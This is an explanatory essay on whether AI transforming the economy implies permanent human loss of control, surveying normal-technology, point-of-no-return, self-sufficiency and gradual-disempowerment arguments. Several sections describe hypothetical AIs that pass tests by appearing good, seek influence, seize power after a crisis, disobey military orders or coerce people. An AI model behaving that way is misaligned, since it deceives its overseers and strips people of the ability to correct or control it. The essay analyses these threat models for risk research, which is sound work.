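AI companies could automate their own research long before AI changed most other jobs. This is a problem for any milestone based on economic effects, because people might lose control of AI before the economy had changed much. AI might also transform the economy while people stayed in charge. Economic transformation and loss of control are easy to confuse because writers describe both the industrial revolution and an AI takeover as "irreversible".

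### Three kinds of irreversible change

A change can be irreversible because nobody can uninvent the technology behind it. Once engineers knew how to build steam engines, they could have built more even if someone had destroyed every existing one.

A change can also be irreversible because people have come to depend on it and going back would do them terrible harm. Cotra gives the example of farm machinery in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. If farmers had to work like medieval peasants, she thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90%. Most of the change that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "practically irreversible" is of this kind.

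A permanent loss of control is different, because humans could not regain control at *any* price.

Humans stayed in charge through the industrial revolution, even though nobody could erase the knowledge it produced and people could not easily stop depending on its machines. One reason is that the machines depended on people even more than people depended on them. Without people, farming would produce nothing, and Cotra says the same has been true of every major sector of the economy. If AI can eventually run and repair itself, this precedent will be much less reassuring.

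### The case for transformation under human control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case that AI could transform the world while people and organisations stay in control. They expect this to happen over decades. Their "normal" technologies include transformative ones such as electricity and the internet.

In a later guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain that they make one argument about how slowly AI's effects will spread and another about control. Readers can accept either argument without the other.

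The argument about speed is that several stages separate a new capability from a changed economy. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate these stages with programming. Developers train a language model, a company builds a code editor around it, individuals begin making simple apps, and eventually people adapt to highly personalised software. Each stage has its own delays, because products have to become reliable, users have to learn new habits, and institutions may need new rules. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of failing to modernise are obvious.

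The harm that mistakes can cause also limits how fast AI can learn. A program can master chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that people can have access to AI without using it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

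This argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. The limits are in hospitals, courts and roads, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. AI as Normal Technology therefore says that a new breakthrough shouldn't cast doubt on its thesis.

The argument about control starts from the difference between intelligence and power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to change one's environment. dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a diagram from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that contrasts two views of how people might lose control. One is that more capable AI inevitably becomes more powerful, and the other, which Narayanan and Kapoor hold, is that institutions and incentives determine how much power a capable system gets. For example, a bank could let a highly capable AI read its accounts without letting it move any money.

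They recommend auditing systems before release, monitoring them in use and giving each one only the access its task requires. Supervising AI would take up a growing share of human work. None of this requires AI to share human values, and they write that achieving such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about control, AI could meet Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI without making an AI takeover any more likely.

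### Replies about adoption and control

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues that the boldest users of AI will set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at the most cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a hospital sepsis-detection tool that missed two thirds of cases, while the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions.

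The two sides disagree even about the present. The guide to the normal-technology view cites a different survey, in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

The users who matter most in AI 2027 are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI Futures Project accepts that factories will take longer, but they aren't central to its scenario. AI companies are good at using AI, and few regulations stop them from using their latest models internally.

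On control, the group agrees that audits and monitoring are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they give people time to find better methods. It compares controlling more advanced AI to guarding against espionage. A good password will stop an ordinary criminal, but an intelligence agency also has to make sure its own staff aren't working for the enemy. This reply depends on AI advancing well beyond human level, but the reply about adoption does not.

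Cotra raises the issue of timing with Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). As they discuss, AI may take a very long time to take over every last job, because the most conservative professions will hold out. But Cotra worries about when the first disastrous use will occur, and people who intend harm won't wait for regulators. She is most concerned that companies will use AI almost entirely to speed up research towards superintelligence and put minimal effort into products. The public would then see few effects until very late.

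They also disagreed about what it would mean for companies to depend on AI. Cotra described humans who are chief executives on paper but have to let AI make every decision because their competitors do. Narayanan thought the world was heading toward this but wasn't sure it was a safety risk. He compared it to companies' dependence on the internet, which no company today could sensibly do without.

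That comparison explains why the dependence would be hard to undo, but an AI, unlike the internet, could choose a company's strategy. An executive who can't overrule an AI without falling behind rivals has lost more control than one who can't go offline. The loss doesn't have to be permanent, though. A government could require every company to leave certain decisions to humans, so that no company would fall behind by complying. This would work only if the government could still overrule AI. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* adds that executives might rely on many narrow tools, in which case no single system would be running the company. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence without anyone seizing it, doubt that such safeguards would last.

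Narayanan expects warnings before anything disastrous happens. He thinks people should assume that every AI model can escape and copy itself, so that they build defences against weak models before strong ones arrive. If a danger did appear without warning, he thinks it would most likely be because people hadn't measured the right things.

Cotra and Narayanan agreed that it would be useful to measure whether AI companies let AIs lead teams, handle procurement and move significant sums of money. Narayanan said his views would change substantially if outsiders could see this happening. METR's recent assessment of Anthropic gave outsiders some view inside the company, but its main finding was about the speed of research, and it doesn't show how much authority the AIs had. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

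### Losing control before growth speeds up

People could still lose control early even if the normal-technology argument is entirely right about the economy. Kokotajlo argued this in 2020 in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, several years before he co-wrote AI 2027.

He thinks forecasters should focus on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could be the day a company finishes training a misaligned system or the day it deploys one, but more probably it would be a longer period in which people gradually lose influence over the future.

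Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from advances in AI, each after a delay:

date growth speeds up = date AI can speed it up + time to put this ability to use

date of no return = date AI can take control + time to put this ability to use

Suppose AI that could automate much of the economy exists by 2030, but companies need six years to build the necessary robots and factories. AI that can outmanoeuvre governments arrives in 2032 and takes a year to do so. People then lose control in 2033, three years before growth speeds up, even though the AI that could automate much of the economy came first.

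Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the economic delay might be longer:

- **Cost.** AI has to be cheaper than ordinary workers to replace them, but an AI that secretly directed a political faction could be worth a million dollars a day.
- **Opposition.** A misaligned AI might only need to convince the people in power that its safeguards had worked and that its critics were paranoid. Respected humans would probably be saying the same.
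- **Secrecy.** In a cold war, governments might keep the best AI for themselves, so it would add little to ordinary economic output.

He also describes a route that doesn't require an AI with its own goals. Persuasion tools could damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on how to make AI safe.

He finds a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy. The example shows that conquest can come before rapid growth, but the losers lost control to other humans, so it doesn't show whether AI could conquer anyone.

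One objection is that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to cause a point of no return, so growth should speed up at least a little first. Kokotajlo replies that growth might not change noticeably until AI had automated, say, 30% of human tasks, and that by then it might also be able to do the tasks needed to take control. His argument would be weaker if companies could develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier technologies, because AI could then speed up growth before much more dangerous versions existed.

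He calls an early point of no return "reasonably likely" and accepts that growth could speed up years before that point. This uncertainty is enough to support his practical conclusion that normal growth figures don't show that people still have time.

### Proofs and growth in 2026

By late 2026, AI could do things that hardly show up in the growth figures. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, and soon afterwards a proof of a major conjecture about computation from the 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof of the second conjecture on the same day. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) describes researchers reacting with both fascination and unease.

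The American economy grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The average since 1947 is 3.1% (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026). One good quarter means little, because the rate varies a lot. It was 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports an estimate of 2.9% for the current quarter.

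Cotra's original threshold for transformative AI was world economic growth of 20–30% a year. US growth is only a rough comparison, but even in the strong third quarter it was less than a quarter of the 20% figure.

Some of the growth also came from building AI rather than from AI doing people's work. Building a data centre adds to output even if its computers never do anything useful. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports an earlier estimate for the third quarter, in which business investment grew at a 12.7% annual rate and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%. Imported chips offset part of this investment's contribution to growth, because imports don't count towards a country's output.

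Mathematics is a small part of the economy, so even a historic proof should barely affect growth. But AI also does well on tests of ordinary work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on a large set of realistic job tasks, while AI's economic effects remained muted. Epoch AI attributes this gap to the test, which doesn't capture everything that jobs involve.

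These results support the claim that economic growth is a poor guide to what AI can do. They don't show whether Kokotajlo or the normal-technology view is right about the danger, because both predict a gap between capability and growth. To decide between them, we would need to know whether AI can gain power over people without first spreading through the economy.

However, other warning signs can appear while growth looks normal, and they help only if people act on them. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls sceptical computer scientists saying twenty years ago that they would worry about an AI takeover once AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved the most famous problems in mathematics. In September, Aaronson wrote that all this had happened and complained that people kept asking for something more dramatic.

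### Self-sufficient AI

In Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra proposed AI self-sufficiency as a milestone, which is much more closely connected to human extinction than economic growth is. An AI population is self-sufficient if, should every human suddenly die, it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely using the chips, factories, power plants and robots that already existed.

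At first, the AIs might run more copies of themselves on the same chips by making their software more efficient. Eventually they would need more hardware, so they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build power stations to run the chips. They would also have to repair everything that broke and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

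The definition of self-sufficient AI depends on deployment as well as ability. AIs that *could* run every power plant wouldn't be self-sufficient if people still ran the plants and there were too few robots to replace them. Cotra considers the dependence on deployment an advantage, because she expects companies to automate AI production within a couple of years of being able to.

AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would lose their power supply and stop running. An AI that wanted to keep pursuing its goals would therefore have reason to wait. Kokotajlo points out a possible exception, an AI that would destroy the world, including itself, to minimise something.

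However, AIs would not need to be self-sufficient to take over. They might control the world while people still did some of the physical work, and could manipulate or force people into building whatever the AIs still lacked. Plantation owners, for example, depended on the labour of enslaved people but still controlled them. Cotra warns against putting off safety measures until AI is obviously self-sufficient.

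### How long self-sufficiency might take

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, disagrees in Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, putting the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it will never happen.

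Lee's main reason is that robots take longer to spread than people expect. Six years before the discussion, he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. Humanoid robots are harder to build, because they need hands as good as human ones and have to last for years without expensive repairs. Lee thinks that even after someone builds a good prototype, producing 100 million to a billion cheap, reliable robots could take 10–20 years.

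Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies, and AI is improving quickly. As she understands it, manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of these robots.

The time needed to build enough robots depends heavily on how many are required. If manufacturers make 10,000 suitable robots this year, double production every year, and none of the robots wear out, it will take them nine years to make five million and 14 years to make 100 million. Cotra talks about AIs needing millions of bodies, which would fit her ten-year forecast. To make 100 million in ten years, manufacturers would have to increase production about 2.6-fold every year.

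Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of the workers' knowledge isn't in any textbook. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there, and that future AIs might learn quickly enough to work out the rest by trial and error. She adds that much more intelligent AIs might invent tiny self-replicating machines, partly based on biology, instead of relying on large numbers of robots.

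AIs could need far fewer people well before they needed none. Lee thinks AI could in theory direct a whole society a decade or more before robots can replace people cheaply. Humans would wear cameras and earpieces and do as they were told, though he hopes they would refuse. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, whereas Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could manage with only thousands of people. If AIs needed only a few thousand people, they might find enough by threatening some and recruiting others, and a strike by everyone else would then give humanity no leverage.

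### From adequacy to supremacy in AI production

Applied to AI production, Cotra's scale of adequacy, parity and supremacy can show how this leverage might shrink.

| Stage in AI production | If all humans stopped working | What this means for human leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | Production would soon stop | AIs can't last without human labour |
| Adequacy | AIs would keep production going, perhaps very slowly | Human labour is still very valuable, but AIs could survive without it |
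| Parity | Production would fall less than if the AIs stopped | AIs contribute more than humans, who may still be better at important tasks |
| Supremacy | Production would speed up | AIs gain nothing from human labour |

Adequacy is roughly the point where AI becomes barely self-sufficient. Cotra expects progress in AI research to come first and produce AIs that learn physical skills from far less data. Reaching the later stages would then mostly require building enough robots and putting AI to work in enough places.

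She thinks that by the time AI reached supremacy in production, it would also outperform humans at practically any physical task with a measurable result. Every country would rely on an automated military, and AIs could easily take over the world "if they wanted to". So even at the top of the scale, a takeover would depend on what the AIs want.

### What the argument has to add

"AI has transformed the economy" doesn't imply "humans can never regain control". To get from one to the other, the argument needs four more premises:

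1. **AI holds power that matters.** It makes decisions that people can't overrule, or it can reach weapons, computers and infrastructure without permission.
2. **Something turns that power against human control.** In the takeover argument, this is a misaligned goal that many AIs share or are willing to pursue together.
3. **People don't stop it in time.** They miss the warnings, disagree about them or find it too expensive to act before the point of no return.
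4. **People can't recover later.** The AIs can do without human labour or compel people to provide it, and they can defeat every later attempt to remove them.

Economic transformation makes the first premise more likely, because a company or government that depends on AI has reason to give it more authority. It also makes the third more likely, because switching AI off would do more economic damage. But it is weak evidence that AIs would share a hostile goal, and unless it extends to the machines and factories that keep AI running, it doesn't support the claim that loss of control would be permanent. In Kokotajlo's scenarios, loss of control can also come before economic transformation, with a few expensive AIs gaining power and neutralising their opponents while the economy is still growing at 3% a year.

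## Gradual loss of control without a takeover

People might also lose control through ordinary decisions by companies, governments and consumers, without any AI planning a revolt. The argument for this assumes that AI can replace people in most of the roles that give them influence, and that competition puts anyone who keeps people in charge at a disadvantage. It doesn't require superintelligence or a hostile goal that many AIs share.

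### Getting what can be measured

Christiano, who doubted that one AI would suddenly gain a decisive advantage, presented an early version of the argument as a two-part story in *What failure looks like* (2019).

The first part is about goals that are hard to measure. A political campaign can try a thousand messages on a voter and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping the voter decide which candidate would make society better, because nobody can quickly tell whether the help was any good. AI can test far more strategies than people can, so Christiano expects it to improve our ability to pursue easily measured goals more than our ability to pursue what we actually want.

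Suppose a city tells an AI to reduce reported burglaries. The AI sends patrols to the right streets, but it also finds that a longer reporting form lowers the figure more easily. Officials notice and add a survey of how safe residents feel. The AI then learns that residents feel safer when they hear less about crime. Christiano expects corrections like the survey to work for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for people to work out the corrections themselves. They then use AI to find them, and that AI also pursues a measurable goal.

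He describes similar changes in business and investing, where companies profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and advisers persuade investors that their money is changing the world. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would get richer for a time, and a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

This scenario requires AI-run institutions as a whole to become too complicated for people to understand and correct, but no single AI has to outthink humanity. That requirement is weaker than Bostrom's first premise, though it still involves AI becoming superior to people in an important way.

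In the second part, some AIs seek influence for its own sake. Like Cotra's Alex, they pass training and tests by appearing good, and for years they make themselves useful. Failures occasionally occur, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. But if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

Eventually society depends on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if they failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes a few of them fail, which disrupts others. The influence-seeking AIs now have more to gain from holding power after the collapse than from continuing to cooperate. Unlike hostile copies organising a revolt, they don't need to agree on a plan beforehand, because they are all responding to the same crisis.

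Christiano calls this "going out with a bang", and only the preparation is gradual. He also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces do not follow it. The leaders try to respond, but they depend on the same machines to do so.

### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if AI improves only incrementally and no AIs coordinate to seek power. Their argument has five steps:

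1. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to create them and pass them on.
2. AI becomes a more competitive substitute in almost all these roles, including making decisions and keeping people company.
3. Competition rewards institutions that use the substitute. Those that insist on keeping people lose ground to those that don't.
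4. Each system weakens the checks on the others. Companies spend their AI profits on influencing laws and public opinion. The state needs its citizens less and can use AI to shape what they believe. A culture that admires efficiency then treats human decision-makers as a nuisance.
5. People can no longer change the direction of society, even though no one has seized power.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, applied the first step to politics in an interview with Wiblin. He called liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that emerged because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily.

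A defender of the paper illustrates the third step with two competing teams of humans and AIs. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same thing, on condition that its humans stay in charge. If that condition leaves B another 2% behind each week, A will be 2.8 times as powerful as B after a year and will win, but its humans will no longer run it.

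For this kind of disempowerment to happen, AI has to be able to replace people in a very wide range of jobs. An AI that could do every office job would not be enough, because a state also needs police officers, soldiers and people to repair the power lines. If Lee is right that cheap, reliable robots are decades away, then so is this kind of disempowerment. People could lose much of their influence before then, but they would still be able to strike.

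### A state that lives on AI companies

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, of which $80 billion comes from taxes on people's wages and spending. If everyone stopped working for a month, the government would lose about $6.7 billion. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. Five AI companies now pay $90 billion of the $100 billion, and everyone else pays $10 billion. A month's strike would cost the government about $0.8 billion, while it would lose $18 billion a year if one of the companies moved to another country.

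The companies complain that human officials take weeks to approve a new data centre. Ministers let AI handle the approvals because a neighbouring country already does. Some citizens protest, but the government hardly needs their taxes, and once it has automated the police, it doesn't need their help to keep order. It pays everyone a generous allowance. Most people get their news from AI systems that the same five companies run, and the coverage is favourable. Ten years later, a new government wants human officials back. Hardly anyone remembers how to do the work, and two of the companies threaten to leave.

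Nobody in this example wanted people to lose control, and every minister had a sensible reason for each decision. The government now has less reason to serve its citizens, but they can still vote, so a further argument is needed to show that they can't make it serve them. States that live on oil revenue are the closest existing comparison. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

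### Owners, voters and honest advisers

In a detailed critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Davidson says he thinks the most convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. He guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misalignment are each ten times as likely as a scenario in which *every* human loses power even though developers have solved the technical problem of alignment.

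His economic objection is that the money would still belong to humans after people stopped earning wages, though ordinary people might end up with very little of it. Some people would still own the companies, the chips and the land. If AIs earned nothing, all income would go to these owners. If AIs earned wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running a copy, and governments could tax whatever was left.

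The paper replies that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but they couldn't if nobody paid for human work. It also argues that legally owning something may not mean controlling it. Britain collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends them.

A reader objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I lost a war against Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. Later British monarchs gave way more peacefully, partly because they knew what had happened to Charles and James. This history is closer to a violent AI takeover in a few countries, followed by surrender in the rest, than to a gradual loss that nobody resists.

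*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate legal form for AI agents, accepts that AIs may come to control much of the economy but makes a similar point about voters, saying that humans "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". Humans would keep these powers in law, but whether they keep them in practice depends on whether AI-run institutions carry out what elected representatives decide, which they fail to do in Christiano's story about the military.

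Davidson also asks why honest AIs wouldn't warn people. The main countries and AI companies have perhaps a few dozen leaders. Each could ask a truthful AI whether they would lose power on the present course, and the AI could help the leaders agree to change it.

Defenders of the paper have several answers:

- **People ignore good advice.** Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela, could have consulted the best economists in the world about price controls. He imposed the controls anyway.
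- **The AI may work for the institution.** An AI that a ministry has trained to follow its rules might refuse to tell a citizen, or even the minister, how to force the ministry to change.
- **Leaders may accept the bargain.** Someone might agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI does as it likes with what they owned.

These answers are more convincing about ordinary citizens than about leaders. Chávez ignored economists but kept his own power. One leader might accept the hundred-year bargain, but humans would lose control altogether only if practically all leaders accepted it or were unable to refuse. If a few people still ruled through obedient AIs, most people would have lost their say, but humanity would not have lost control in the sense that matters for the takeover argument.

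The two sides also mean different things by "aligned". The paper uses the word for an AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. It accepts that an AI aligned with what humanity would want after careful reflection would solve the problem. Davidson says that even the weaker form of alignment would make him much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AIs that seek power.

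Davidson thinks the argument is most distinctive when AIs are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, and he doubts this would last. Developers would give millions of AIs the job of improving alignment. If these AIs were honest enough to do the job, each generation would be better aligned than the last. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would again come from AIs seeking power. But Davidson imagines superintelligent researchers who think more than a hundred times as fast as people and work on the problem for years. Human-level AIs might make much slower progress, so his reassurance is weaker when the argument doesn't assume superintelligence.

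Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies selling slightly misaligned AIs that give their users an advantage over other people. Users grow accustomed to letting the AIs spend some resources on the AIs' own aims. They come to think this is fair, and most choose AIs that don't tell them what humanity is losing, even though honest ones are available. People who object use less AI and own a shrinking share of the economy.

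### Handing over decisions on purpose

People might also give up control knowingly. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone building AI at a big lab who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he thought it much better than everyone dying.

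Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told a Harvard audience that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He urged them to reject it.

The dispute became public on 25 November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars, in that refusing to let AI decide starts to look irresponsible once it is demonstrably better than people at preventing deaths.

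Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical" cases over to AI, though he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* mentions a possible economy in which AIs decide how to distribute resources among people, perhaps using values derived from human ones.

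Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he did not address his previous remarks. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had already rejected a "handover" of society to AI. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

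Axios relied partly on unnamed sources, and Anthropic's rivals have commercial reasons to criticise it, so the episode is weak evidence about what any company would do. It is better evidence that people in the industry are openly discussing a voluntary transfer of power, which makes it harder to argue that humans would never knowingly give up control. The episode also shows that some people would resist. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, told Axios that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity and not to robots.

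Most people in this dispute are talking about superintelligence, but the pressure to delegate could begin long before superintelligence exists, since a hospital might defer to an AI that is only slightly better than its doctors at diagnosis.

People can delegate a decision without losing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. Passengers, for example, can choose where to go without knowing how to fly the plane. Davidson goes further, saying that refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a "grave mistake" because people are often selfish and incompetent.

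The danger of handing a decision to AI depends mainly on whether people can take it back. A city that lets AI drive every car can still ban the cars, provided people have some other way to get around. If it also lets AI decide whether anyone may ban them, it gives up the power to reverse its choice. Giving up that power would be dangerous even if the AI seemed well aligned, because nobody could correct a mistake that appeared later.

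### Whether the loss would be permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Depending on AI, or delegating to it for a time, doesn't meet this standard. In the example of the state that depends on AI companies, the new government would be in serious trouble, but it could still train officials and negotiate with other countries to stop the companies playing them off against each other.

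Davidson thinks people could deal with problems like this as they emerged. A sudden takeover might leave no time to respond, but a gradual loss of influence would give people years to study the problem, with help from AI. Duvenaud and his co-authors doubt that people could coordinate well enough, because the companies and governments that moved fastest would gain the most power in the meantime.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. He finds that the paper by Kulveit and colleagues includes feedback that worsens the loss of control but none that slows it. He expects people to organise, fight over AI and sometimes reverse its spread, so many different futures are possible. Fear of advanced AI might itself cause social upheaval before the technology arrives.

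This is a strong objection to the claim that gradual disempowerment is the default, but a weaker one to the claim that it is possible, because protest can fail. Christiano expects popular movements for reform but thinks they will mostly be badly directed, since people will sense that something is wrong without knowing what to change. Resistance would also work better early on, while companies still need workers and armies still need soldiers.

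*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) puts this loss of leverage in mathematical form. It considers a proposal to give AIs rights to own property and make contracts, so that they have a reason to keep trading with people. The paper finds that such an arrangement protects humans only while:

AI's dependence on humans + AI's cost of conflict > share of resources humans need

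If human help is worth 4% of the world's resources to the AIs, they would lose another 3% in a conflict, and humans need 5%, then trade is safe, because the first two add up to 7%, which is more than humans need. If AIs stop needing human help, that total falls to 3% and the protection fails. It would return if the economy grew so much that humans needed only 1%. People could also preserve their leverage by keeping control of chips and data centres, or through laws that still bound the AIs after they no longer needed people.

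The result assumes that AIs want the resources humans have and will take them when doing so benefits them. This is close to Bostrom's premise about power-seeking, which the argument from gradual disempowerment was meant to avoid. Without that premise, competition between human-run institutions has to explain the whole loss of control, and people who still controlled those institutions could stop the process.

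Humans may lose control without a battle, but the loss is permanent only if they could not win control back by force. The state would have to keep running even if practically everyone opposed it and refused to work or fight for it, which means that robots would do most of the policing and soldiering. One critic of stories like Christiano's complains that they mislead readers into thinking there are no robot armies, when all the armies that matter would by then be robotic.

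If someone can show that such a lock-in is likely, the gradual argument supports Bostrom's conclusion that the result is irreversible. It doesn't support his claim that people get only one chance, since they would have years to change course. It also doesn't involve a sudden seizure of power or require one AI to gain a decisive advantage.

In most versions, extinction is also no longer the expected result. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people might remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing their influence. Whether this would be an existential catastrophe depends on how much the power to decide humanity's future is worth. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction is plausible, because humans need a lot of land, food and energy that AI-run institutions might put to other uses. Mowshowitz says in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that humans are unlikely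 to survive for long once AIs control the future, but in his scenario AI is already superintelligent.

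## The objection that a weak claim is defended and a strong one used

"AI will transform the economy" is much easier to defend than "AI may permanently disempower humanity". Someone who gives evidence only for the first claim but concludes the second has left out most of the argument. The omission is easy to miss in conversation. If a sceptic questions disempowerment, the speaker can talk about growth and jobs, then return to disempowerment once the sceptic is satisfied.

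### The motte and the bailey

In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this pattern after the medieval motte-and-bailey castle. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, which is safe but dark and damp. The bailey is the pleasant land around it, protected by little more than a ditch. People live in the bailey, retreat to the motte when attackers come in force, and return when the attackers give up. In a debate, the bailey is the claim someone wants to make, and the motte is a duller claim they can defend.

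Shackel was attacking postmodernist philosophy. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped popularise the term, illustrates it in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) with the slogan "reality is socially constructed". The slogan can mean that people see the world through the categories of their culture, so that a bluish green counts as blue in one place and green in another, which hardly anyone would dispute. It can also mean that no world exists independently of us, a far more exciting claim that Shackel considers false.

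Sometimes the weak claim and the strong one come from redefining a word. Michel Foucault wrote that people should understand "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel substitutes this definition for the word "truth" in a passage where Foucault ties truth to power, and the passage turns into ordinary remarks about institutions. Readers can test an argument about transformative AI in the same way, by replacing "transformative AI" with its definition and checking whether the conclusion still seems to follow.

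Shackel later explained that a motte-and-bailey is strictly a feature of a doctrine, or body of claims, rather than a fallacy in itself. The fallacy is to offer reasons for the motte as if they were reasons for the bailey. A doctrine can therefore have this feature even if some of its supporters defend only the motte and others assert only the bailey. This matters for AI risk, where the person forecasting economic growth is often not the person warning about takeover.

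### Critics who come close

No prominent critic seems to have made this objection to transformative AI in particular, so any statement of it is a reconstruction from related complaints. Even people who know both AI risk and motte-and-bailey arguments well rarely raise it. In a forum thread, *What motte and baileys are rationalists most likely to engage in?*, members of an online community with a strong interest in AI risk were asked to name the ones they use themselves. They suggested religion, Bayesian statistics and the word "rationalist", but not AI.

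The closest example is a comment on a 2021 post by Sam Clarke, *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance of shaping AI development*. Clarke, an AI governance researcher, distinguishes two kinds of argument that AI deserves attention. A general argument is that transformative AI may arrive this century and would be one of our best chances to influence the long-term future. A specific argument also includes an account of how things go wrong, such as a scenario like Christiano's. Clarke thinks the general argument is stronger.

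The commenter replied with an imaginary conversation. Alice, a safety researcher, persuades Bob that advanced AI will have a huge impact on the world. Bob concludes that AI mustn't discriminate against people of colour and that armies shouldn't use it. Alice is glad he agrees, and tells him to work on training AI from human feedback so that it doesn't pursue unintended goals. The commenter felt that Alice had tricked Bob, because she had given him a reason to care about AI but not about her particular problem, and compared her argument to a motte-and-bailey. Clarke agreed that people should work on whichever problem convinced them.

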